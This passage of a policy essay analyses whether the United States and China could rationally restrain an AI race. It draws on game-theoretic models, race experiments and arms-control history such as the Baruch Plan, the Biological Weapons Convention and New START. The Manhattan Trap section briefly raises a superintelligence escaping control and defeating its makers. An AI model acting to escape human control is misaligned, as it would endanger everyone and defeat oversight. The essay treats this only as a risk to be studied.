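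States without a say in these decisions, however, would not necessarily favour restraint. For a country with one doctor for every few thousand people, a delay in medical AI may be a more immediate danger than losing control of a superintelligence. That same month, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in the series to be held in a developing country. Safety was one of its seven themes, but the organisers put far more emphasis on access to computing power, jobs and public services. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, but its commitments are voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

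### The charge of a two-power cartel

If Washington and Beijing struck a bargain, many governments would suspect them of protecting their own position. India made a similar complaint after its nuclear tests in 1998, when Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, described the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal rules as "nuclear apartheid". Xi made a milder version of this complaint in Shanghai when he warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". But China would be one of the two privileged powers under such a bargain, and after meeting Xi in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" for the two countries.

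How fair the charge is depends on whom the bargain restricts. If the two governments make their own companies test models for longer before release, India gets the latest product a few weeks later and gains some protection. If they decide who else may buy chips or train a model, they make their lead of some months permanent. MIRI's draft treaty would do this through its two-member council, and any plan to control chips the way uranium is controlled would do it to a lesser degree.

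The usual defence of an agreement between only two governments is that they can reach one in months, while 193 may need decades, and that an outsider who believes the danger is close should prefer an unfair agreement to none. This argument supports letting the two begin with limits on themselves, but it only weakly supports letting them write everyone else's rules. Those rules need other countries' help to work, and states that had no part in making them will be slower to report a hidden data centre. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least promised its members without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear energy. An AI agreement would probably have to offer other countries something similar, such as guaranteed computing time, along with a vote on any limit that applied to them.

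### What middle powers could do

Some people want middle powers to act on AI without waiting for the leading states to include them. Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers must act together. He said his government was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the companies that own the largest data centres). Supporters of this approach want these countries to pool their computing power and talent and build capable models of their own. That would make them less dependent, but it would also add another competitor to the race unless the project accepted stricter limits than the others.

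The coalition of middle powers that Eva B and co-authors propose would use trade restrictions to press the superpowers into stopping. These countries should have plenty of leverage, since both superpowers depend on them for chips, but Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, and nearly all of them trade heavily with both superpowers. The MATCH Act is an example of Washington putting pressure on the Dutch instead. A joint threat to cut off both superpowers is therefore not very credible, at least until these governments fear something more than losing their main ally.

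Other states could more realistically set conditions on access to their markets. The European Union can already order a dangerous model off its market, and a developer that wants to sell to 450 million people has a reason to comply. If Japan, Brazil, India and Canada adopted the same tests, skipping them would be expensive. These conditions would not stop a model that a developer used only internally, or one whose weights anyone could download.

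Middle powers can also examine AI models themselves, as Britain's AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A group of such institutes could ask for several weeks with each new model, share the work, and tell their governments what they found before the model went on sale. They would need the developers' cooperation, except for Chinese models released as open weights.

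## Whether restraint can be rational between rivals

Other countries can't make the United States or China slow down, so the two will probably do so only if each expects to gain from it. Realists, who explain what states do mainly by their need for security and power, doubt that either would.

### The realist objection

Nobody can make a nuclear power pay for breaking a treaty the way a court can make a company pay for breaking a contract. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why this causes trouble even among states that only want to keep what they have. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten Germany's trade and colonies. AI creates the same problem, because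 a model that finds holes in American networks so that engineers can repair them will also find holes in Chinese ones, and Beijing can't tell which use Washington intends.

Jervis adds that leaders can't bind their successors. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, lasted less than fifteen months. Even a Chinese leader who completely trusted one American president would have to worry about the next.

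*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the objection as a formula. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most human mental work.) A state's security equals its own AI capability minus a positive multiple of its rival's, where the multiple represents the strength of the rivalry. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a state that pauses to do more safety work becomes less secure whenever its rival carries on. Each state therefore does as little safety work as it can.

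Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argues that restraint is harder to sustain with superintelligence than with nuclear weapons. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Ash at length before disagreeing. In Ash's argument, a country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics think, building it is the same as using it. A state that kept its promise not to build one would therefore have nothing to strike back with when it discovered that its rival had cheated. The post also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks racing ahead would be so easy and tempting that any arms control agreement would be "extremely unstable".

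If they are right, a government that holds back depends on its rival's honesty to stay independent. But the formula omits disasters that would strike both countries, and including one can change the answer.

### Adding a shared disaster

In an invented example, two rival states each choose whether to race or restrain themselves, and higher numbers are better outcomes. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is better for each state whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. So both race and get 2, though both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

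Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster that leaves both sides with a payoff of 0. The chance of disaster is 30% if one side races and 40% if both do. The table shows a state's expected payoff with and without this risk.

| The state's choice | Rival restrains, no risk | Rival races, no risk | Rival restrains, with risk | Rival races, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.7 |
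| Race | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Racing alone now yields 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than 3, so a state that is sure of its rival's restraint should hold back too. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because 1.2 is more than 0.7. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, which makes this an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Neither state wants to race if the other holds back, but either might race for fear that the other will.

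The outcome then depends on what each government believes about the danger and about its rival. In this example, racing alone is not worthwhile if it carries more than a 25% risk. If American leaders put that risk at 30% and Chinese leaders put it at 20%, the Chinese expect 3.2 from racing alone and will race. The Americans, if they know this, will race too, although they would have preferred a deal. Because the less worried government's decision to race leads both to race, the more worried one has a selfish reason to share its evidence.

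Trust matters just as much. Let *q* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint yields 3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*) and racing yields 2.8*q* + 1.2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better only if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Few American officials are that confident that China would keep its promises about AI, and Chinese officials probably have similar doubts about the United States.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the main driver of the security dilemma, and the example supports this. If losing the race were as bad as the disaster (0 instead of 1), a state would need to be 86% confident that its rival would hold back. If the loser kept 1.8, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see. In the argument over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the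 Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". They disagreed about how bad losing would be, as Ash and his critics do. Greater resilience would make losing less harmful.

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* adds that cooperation is easier when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. With AI, the two kinds of preparation are hard to tell apart, at least in hacking.

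### How bad the disaster has to be

The LessWrong post gives a general rule for when a race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. In this rule, winning with a well-behaved superintelligence is a gain of *W*, a disaster is a loss of *D*, and building nothing is 0. If the chance of disaster is *p*, racing against a rival that has stopped is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*W* > *pD*, or equivalently *p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*). If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, *p* must be below 10%.

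Ash thinks mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. Under this rule, a threshold of 50% implies that extinction is only as bad as victory is good, which would be a strange view for a government. It may be less strange for an individual leader, because, as one commenter on the post points out, a person who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing could place a very high value on getting it soon.

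The post also correctly notes that the limit doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. But how bad losing would be still affects how much trust a state needs, as the 71% and 86% figures show. Ash's fear can therefore make the good outcome harder to reach, even though it can't turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon asked the same question about the speed of development. In their model, getting AGI first is worth *A*, getting it second is worth *B*, and if either country hurries, both lose *c*. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a hasty one. Hurrying while the rival is careful raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*, so the expected gain before subtracting *c* is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are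 in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and in an assurance game if it is less. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared loss of just over 2 is enough to make restraint stable. Coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, but hurrying raises the chance of coming first only from 50% to 75%.

Rivals usually meet more than once, and the threat of future retaliation can deter them from cheating. But AGI would end the game, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which it has some chance of arriving in each round. If the prize for coming first outweighs the shared harm from a disaster, the countries can still hold back while AGI is distant, provided that careful development is more profitable in the meantime. The temptation to race grows as AGI gets closer, which supports Aschenbrenner's worry about the final stage. If the harm outweighs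 the prize but haste is more profitable for now, as it seems to be for AI companies, restraint can instead get easier as AGI approaches, because the disaster starts to matter more than short-term revenue. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that risks which accumulate over time could create conditions for the United States and China to cooperate.

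Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states, one of which may be ahead of the other. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. For evenly matched, bitter rivals who know fairly well what building superintelligence takes, their formulas imply that both race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust, and above 8.9 each holds back whatever the other does.

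When one side has a large lead, it may pause while the laggard races. If the frontrunner would win 88% of the time when both acted alike, this happens when losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The frontrunner's lead lets it be careful, while the laggard has so little chance otherwise that it accepts the danger. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". It is a worry for anyone who expects the United States to set a good example by stopping first.

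In the model, a pause removes all of the risk and somebody still wins the race safely afterwards, which makes restraint easier to justify. If a real pause removed only half of the risk, governments would need to fear the disaster more before they agreed to pause. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the public call to prohibit superintelligence, but readers can check the mathematics for themselves.

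### Why a lead and less hostility both help

States can also choose how hard to race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and that team's *s* is the chance that the AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is enmity. It ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers defeat as bad as disaster.

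Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going slightly below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore better when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply when *s* > Δ/*e*. If the leader goes above Δ/*e*, the follower will cut its own safety and win. If the leader goes below, it only makes its own AI more dangerous. So the leader's safety settles at the lead divided by the enmity, with a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is whatever remains:

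| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the lead helps as much as halving the enmity. People who want to keep the United States ahead and people who want it to get on better with China can both cite this result. But a policy can improve either the lead or the enmity at the expense of the other. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.375.

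Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's, which is how much the follower dreads the leader's victory. The leader's enmity doesn't matter because the leader wins. On this model, an American government that wanted room to be careful would have a reason to convince China that an American victory would be bearable.

More competitors generally raise the risk of disaster, and so does more information. Suppose that enmity is at its maximum and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they take full precautions and the risk is zero. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. With five teams, the three figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. Information raises the risk because a team that learns its rival is close behind has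 to cut safety to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and cutting safety helps a lot, sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. And when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut safety.

This concerns only information about how capable each side is, so it isn't a case against all openness about AI. The teams in the model can't make agreements, so they gain nothing from knowing whether a rival is keeping one. For governments that do want an agreement, that information could be worth the extra pressure.

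*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each would expect to be worse off if it achieved AGI, because a firm that drops out can still suffer from a disaster that another firm causes. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Mergers can improve matters in some cases, but they conflict with the aim of keeping AI from making a few companies too powerful.

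### How long leads last

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States did, and its first two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the American one. Leads in AI have been shorter. OpenAI previewed o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released the comparable R1 four months later. In 2026 the best open models have been about four to eight months behind the leading models.

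These numbers measure how long the follower takes to reach the point where the leader used to be. The leader may stay in front for much longer. The United States has been ahead of China in frontier AI for years, even though China has never been far behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* offers a rough way to judge whether a lead is large enough to allow full precautions. In its model, a leader with a lead of 1 can take every precaution and still tie with a follower that takes none. Suppose full precautions would delay the United States by eighteen months, the middle of the one to two years that Amodei wants, and that it is six months ahead. Its lead is then 1/3. Against a rival with maximum enmity, the United States would take a third of the precautions it should. At an enmity of 0.5 it would take two thirds, and it could take all of them only if enmity fell to 1/3. Nobody knows the real numbers,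 but on these assumptions a six-month lead isn't enough by itself.

How countries' leads in AI grow or shrink might change once AI does most AI research. There is little evidence on whether leads would then grow or shrink, because no country has yet fully automated its AI research.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want a national project, like the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for such a project are also reasons against it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this. But a machine that powerful could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it.

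If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more likely. Gradual improvement would give other countries time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage would require a very fast jump in ability. That would leave researchers little time to work out how to control the AI. Katzke and Futerman also warn that rivals might go to war to stop a US project. They add that if the project succeeded, the few Americans in charge of it would have more power than the rest of the country, and democracy might not survive that.

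Secrecy won't help much. If China can spy on the project, it can steal the results and keep up. If it can't, it has more reason to attack before the project is finished.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will. The earlier example required 71%. The difference comes entirely from how much better mutual restraint is than racing, and the payoffs in both examples are invented. Whether someone accepts these payoffs, and therefore the 11% threshold, will depend on how dangerous they already think superintelligence is.

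A sensible government could end up racing. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will then go ahead. To change that decision, China would have to bring the United States' estimate of that 20% chance below 10%.

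In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon rejects the assumption that AGI would cancel out nuclear weapons. He argues that no country could rehearse a perfect first strike, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, losing control might be less disastrous than Katzke and Futerman suppose, but coming second would also be less disastrous, because the loser could still deter an attack. His argument therefore weakens the case for racing at least as much as the case against it. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its missiles were about to become useless might still attack.

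Sarah Kreps, another contributor, fears a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that haste is the problem, because companies and countries already cut corners to keep up. Kreps may be right about uncertainty, but a country in a close race has strong reason to hide what it can do, so a faster race would probably not be an open one.

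A more practical difficulty is deciding what to give up. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. But the companies trying to build superintelligence sell each step towards it as a product. A government that wanted all the commercial benefits without the danger would have to decide where to stop, and its rival might stop somewhere else.

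The leader also has to show that it won't abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in which one state is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to persuade its rival not to attack first. To do so, it sends a signal that affects how much it would later gain by using the advantage against the rival. A speech about peaceful intentions should persuade nobody, because the leader loses nothing by contradicting it. Few leaders would want to give the rival some means of hurting them if they broke their word, but that would be more convincing.

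### What people do in simulated races

Researchers cannot run a trial race between superpowers, so they have studied how people play games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up people recruited online, 340 of whom finished. Each played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payment. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied. But a winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who had played Unsafe in every round, and half that for someone who had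 done so in half the rounds.

The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% and when it was 60%, though they had predicted safer play at 90%. People's general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more. In one analysis, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, and it narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis they had planned. Still, the pattern is consistent with the assurance game.

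The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players chose Safe in a round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

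The payoffs help explain why restraint was so hard. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. But a player who chose Unsafe just once, against an opponent who always chose Safe, had a 10% risk of losing everything and would otherwise win the whole prize, for an expected payoff of about 99. A tiny amount of cheating was enough to win, which is what Aschenbrenner fears about superintelligence. However, a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, which leaves out the main reason for restraint between states. The results are therefore more relevant to companies risking their own money than to governments risking everyone's lives.

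War games come closer to the real situation but are harder to measure. Katzke and Futerman cite one in which states that were losing the race to very powerful AI regularly went to war with the leader. In the game, Intelligence Rising, players run governments and companies, and its facilitators drew their conclusions from 43 sessions over four years. The sessions were not a controlled experiment, and the rules the facilitators wrote may have encouraged some of the recurring patterns they reported. Players also face no real consequences for starting a war, so they may attack more readily than real leaders would.

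## Whether states have given up military advantages before

Simulated races are a weak guide to what governments do when their survival may be at stake, so this section looks at what governments have done. Realists predict that rivals will almost never give up a weapon they think they need, and the record partly supports them. Governments have limited useful weapons several times, but seldom the ones they valued most, and some of the best-known limits have since lapsed.

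### Why inspections can prevent a deal

A state could reassure a rival that it isn't cheating by allowing inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is often too dangerous, because inspections also reveal other military information. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

In their model, state B promises state A that it won't arm. In each period B can cheat by investing *k* in a new weapon, which works with probability *λ*. If it doesn't work yet, A notices the attempt with probability *τ*. Leaving out a small discount for delay, B keeps its promise if

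[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B, and *S* is the most A can offer B for keeping the deal. The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating, since the deal ends if the weapon works or if A notices, and the right side is what B expects to gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If the weapon has a 10% chance of working in each period, A needs at least a 33% chance of noticing. If B can arm twice as fast, A needs an 88% chance. This sets a minimum for how closely A must watch. The maximum is the point beyond which A learns so much about B's defences that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. If spies and satellites alone can reach the minimum, B doesn't have to let anyone in.

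Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed only cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon was. This result assumes that a cheating state can't get far before the other reacts, which wouldn't hold if there were a sudden leap in AI.

Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from the great powers between the world wars, Iraq after 1990, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases matter, but that figure doesn't measure what share of failed negotiations the theory explains. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves and argue from documents rather than statistics, but the documents fit the theory well.

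In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. The Americans scrapped ships they had already begun to build. The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Naval competition stayed low until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. The same powers never managed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have watched for this, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them. It feared they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", as a minister called Britain's shortage of arms.

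The most disturbing case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. A government that refused to let foreigners into its AI laboratories might likewise be protecting something other than a forbidden project.

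### The offer to give up the bomb

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. Under the plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations that June, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous facility, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors would have wide access, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working.

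The Soviet Union instead wanted governments to destroy all bombs within three months and work out controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then stopped it in the Security Council. The Americans gave up nothing, and the Soviets later built their own bomb.

The plan would have stopped Stalin's programme while only the Americans knew how to make a bomb. It also had a severe form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. No satellites existed, so only inspectors travelling around the Soviet Union could have reassured Washington, and they would have found the factories and railways that American bombers would want to hit. The Americans had similar worries. In 1951 the CIA wrote that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons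 but would raise the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". Secrecy may not fully explain why the plan failed, since historians still argue about whether either government really wanted an agreement.

This is the closest precedent for a treaty against superintelligence, because it was an attempt to stop a decisive technology while one country led and another was catching up. It failed partly because the two countries disagreed over who should go first. China would have a similar complaint about a halt that left American chip controls in place until the checks were working.

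### A ban that nobody could check

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same, and by 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks. It gave up only a modest military advantage, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and the United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Cheap biological weapons would mainly have helped countries that couldn't afford nuclear ones.

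The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries but provided for no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets had helped draft the convention, but they then greatly expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A defector revealed the scale of the programme in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

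Coe and Vaynman don't discuss this case at length, but their theory suggests that the ban would fail. A weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory, so outsiders had little chance of noticing a violation. The United States kept its promise mainly because it no longer wanted the weapons much, and Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases because they need no deal. The convention is therefore weak evidence that states will give up something they value. Later attempts to add inspections faced the same trade-off, as in 2001, when the United States rejected a proposed system partly to protect its biodefence work and its drug companies' secrets.

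The Soviet programme is a serious warning for AI, because software is even easier to hide than bacteria. The United States trusted the Soviets and was cheated, but its nuclear weapons still protected it from ruin.

### Stopping the spread of the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has been much more successful, although four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

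It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Most members had never come close to building a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes under American pressure, and American protection made it easier for many allies to do without nuclear weapons. How much a state loses by giving up weapons also depends on what happens later. Ukraine returned about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads to Russia in the 1990s in exchange for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. The warheads might not have protected Ukraine, because Moscow had kept the launch codes, but other governments noticed that Ukraine was invaded after giving them up.

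The treaty's inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency, mostly check nuclear material. Coe and Vaynman's theory helps explain why this works. Enrichment plants and reactors are usually large, few and hard to disguise, and many are civilian, so inspecting them reveals few military secrets. Turning the material into a warhead takes less space and looks like ordinary work with explosives, so enforcing a ban on that step would require inspecting many military bases. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors likewise monitored civilian nuclear plants closely and military sites much less.

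Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously held that they must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion. They have got rid of many weapons. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that it had 12,187 in January 2026. But that total includes retired warheads, and the number in military stockpiles rose by roughly 130 over the previous year, to 9,745.

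Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and nobody inspects the five recognized nuclear-weapon states for progress. If the United States and China asked other countries to forgo frontier AI in exchange for restraining their own development, those countries would have good reason to want deadlines and penalties written into the agreement.

### Weapons that satellites could count

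In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the chance to defend their whole territories against missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defended sites, later reduced to one. The Americans built theirs in North Dakota and closed it in 1976, within months of finishing it. Both sides could agree to this out of self-interest. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration wanted disarmament, stability and an advantage over the Soviets, and thought the treaty would help with all three.

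The two countries also froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972. The United States had proposed a similar freeze eight years earlier, but it would have required inspectors inside both countries' weapons factories, which neither wanted. By 1972 each country could count the other's launch silos by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. The agreement therefore limited launchers, and both countries then put several warheads on each missile. If governments limited AI training by counting chips, developers could similarly put their effort into better algorithms.

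Satellites were not enough to verify limits on missiles carried by trucks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them. In earlier talks the Americans had demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", but they then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America and could learn secrets such as stealth technology. The final treaty required less intrusive inspections. American inspectors watched the gate of one Soviet missile factory and used a sensor that could tell a banned missile from a very similar permitted one without revealing the permitted one's design.

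The change was also political. Gorbachev's government had concluded that its generals resisted inspections largely to hide waste and disorder, whose exposure would embarrass the army but not endanger the country. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues more generally that political upheaval at home can open the way to arms control. If so, the timing of an AI agreement would be hard to plan.

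Both treaties lasted about thirty years. American satellites detected an illegal Soviet radar under construction at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. But the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's response. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of testing a banned cruise missile and complaining that China, which had never joined, was free to build such weapons.

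NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, draws the harsher conclusion that Washington tends to ignore cheating to protect negotiations, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The slow response to Krasnoyarsk gives this some support. Even so, three decades would be far more than Amodei needs to slow AI by a year or two, though MIRI's treaty might have to last longer than either of these agreements did.

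### After New START

The last limits on American and Russian strategic weapons expired on 5 February 2026. Under New START, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The checks included 18 on-site inspections a year and data exchanges every six months, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

New START's limits on nuclear weapons more or less held for years without inspections, probably because the United States and Russia could still watch each other from space and neither wanted to pay for an arms race. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in early 2023 over American support for Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that, according to the US State Department, Russia did not then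 exceed the limits on a large scale. It may have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024.

President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Trump said he wanted a better treaty instead. A week after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said the country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

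The Federation estimates that if both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles, submarines and bombers can carry, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, but it thinks this is very unlikely. The Americans could arm their bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to submarines would take many months. According to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, the Stockholm institute SIPRI expects both countries' deployments to rise in the coming years.

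Negotiations have barely begun. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the declaration included no reductions or timetable for negotiations (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). "It’s not an easy thing to do – give them up," Trump said of nuclear weapons (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

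China is the main obstacle to the nuclear treaty that Trump wants. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Beijing says the United States and Russia have to cut their arsenals first. An American official, quoted by RFE/RL, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate" now that the United States faces several.

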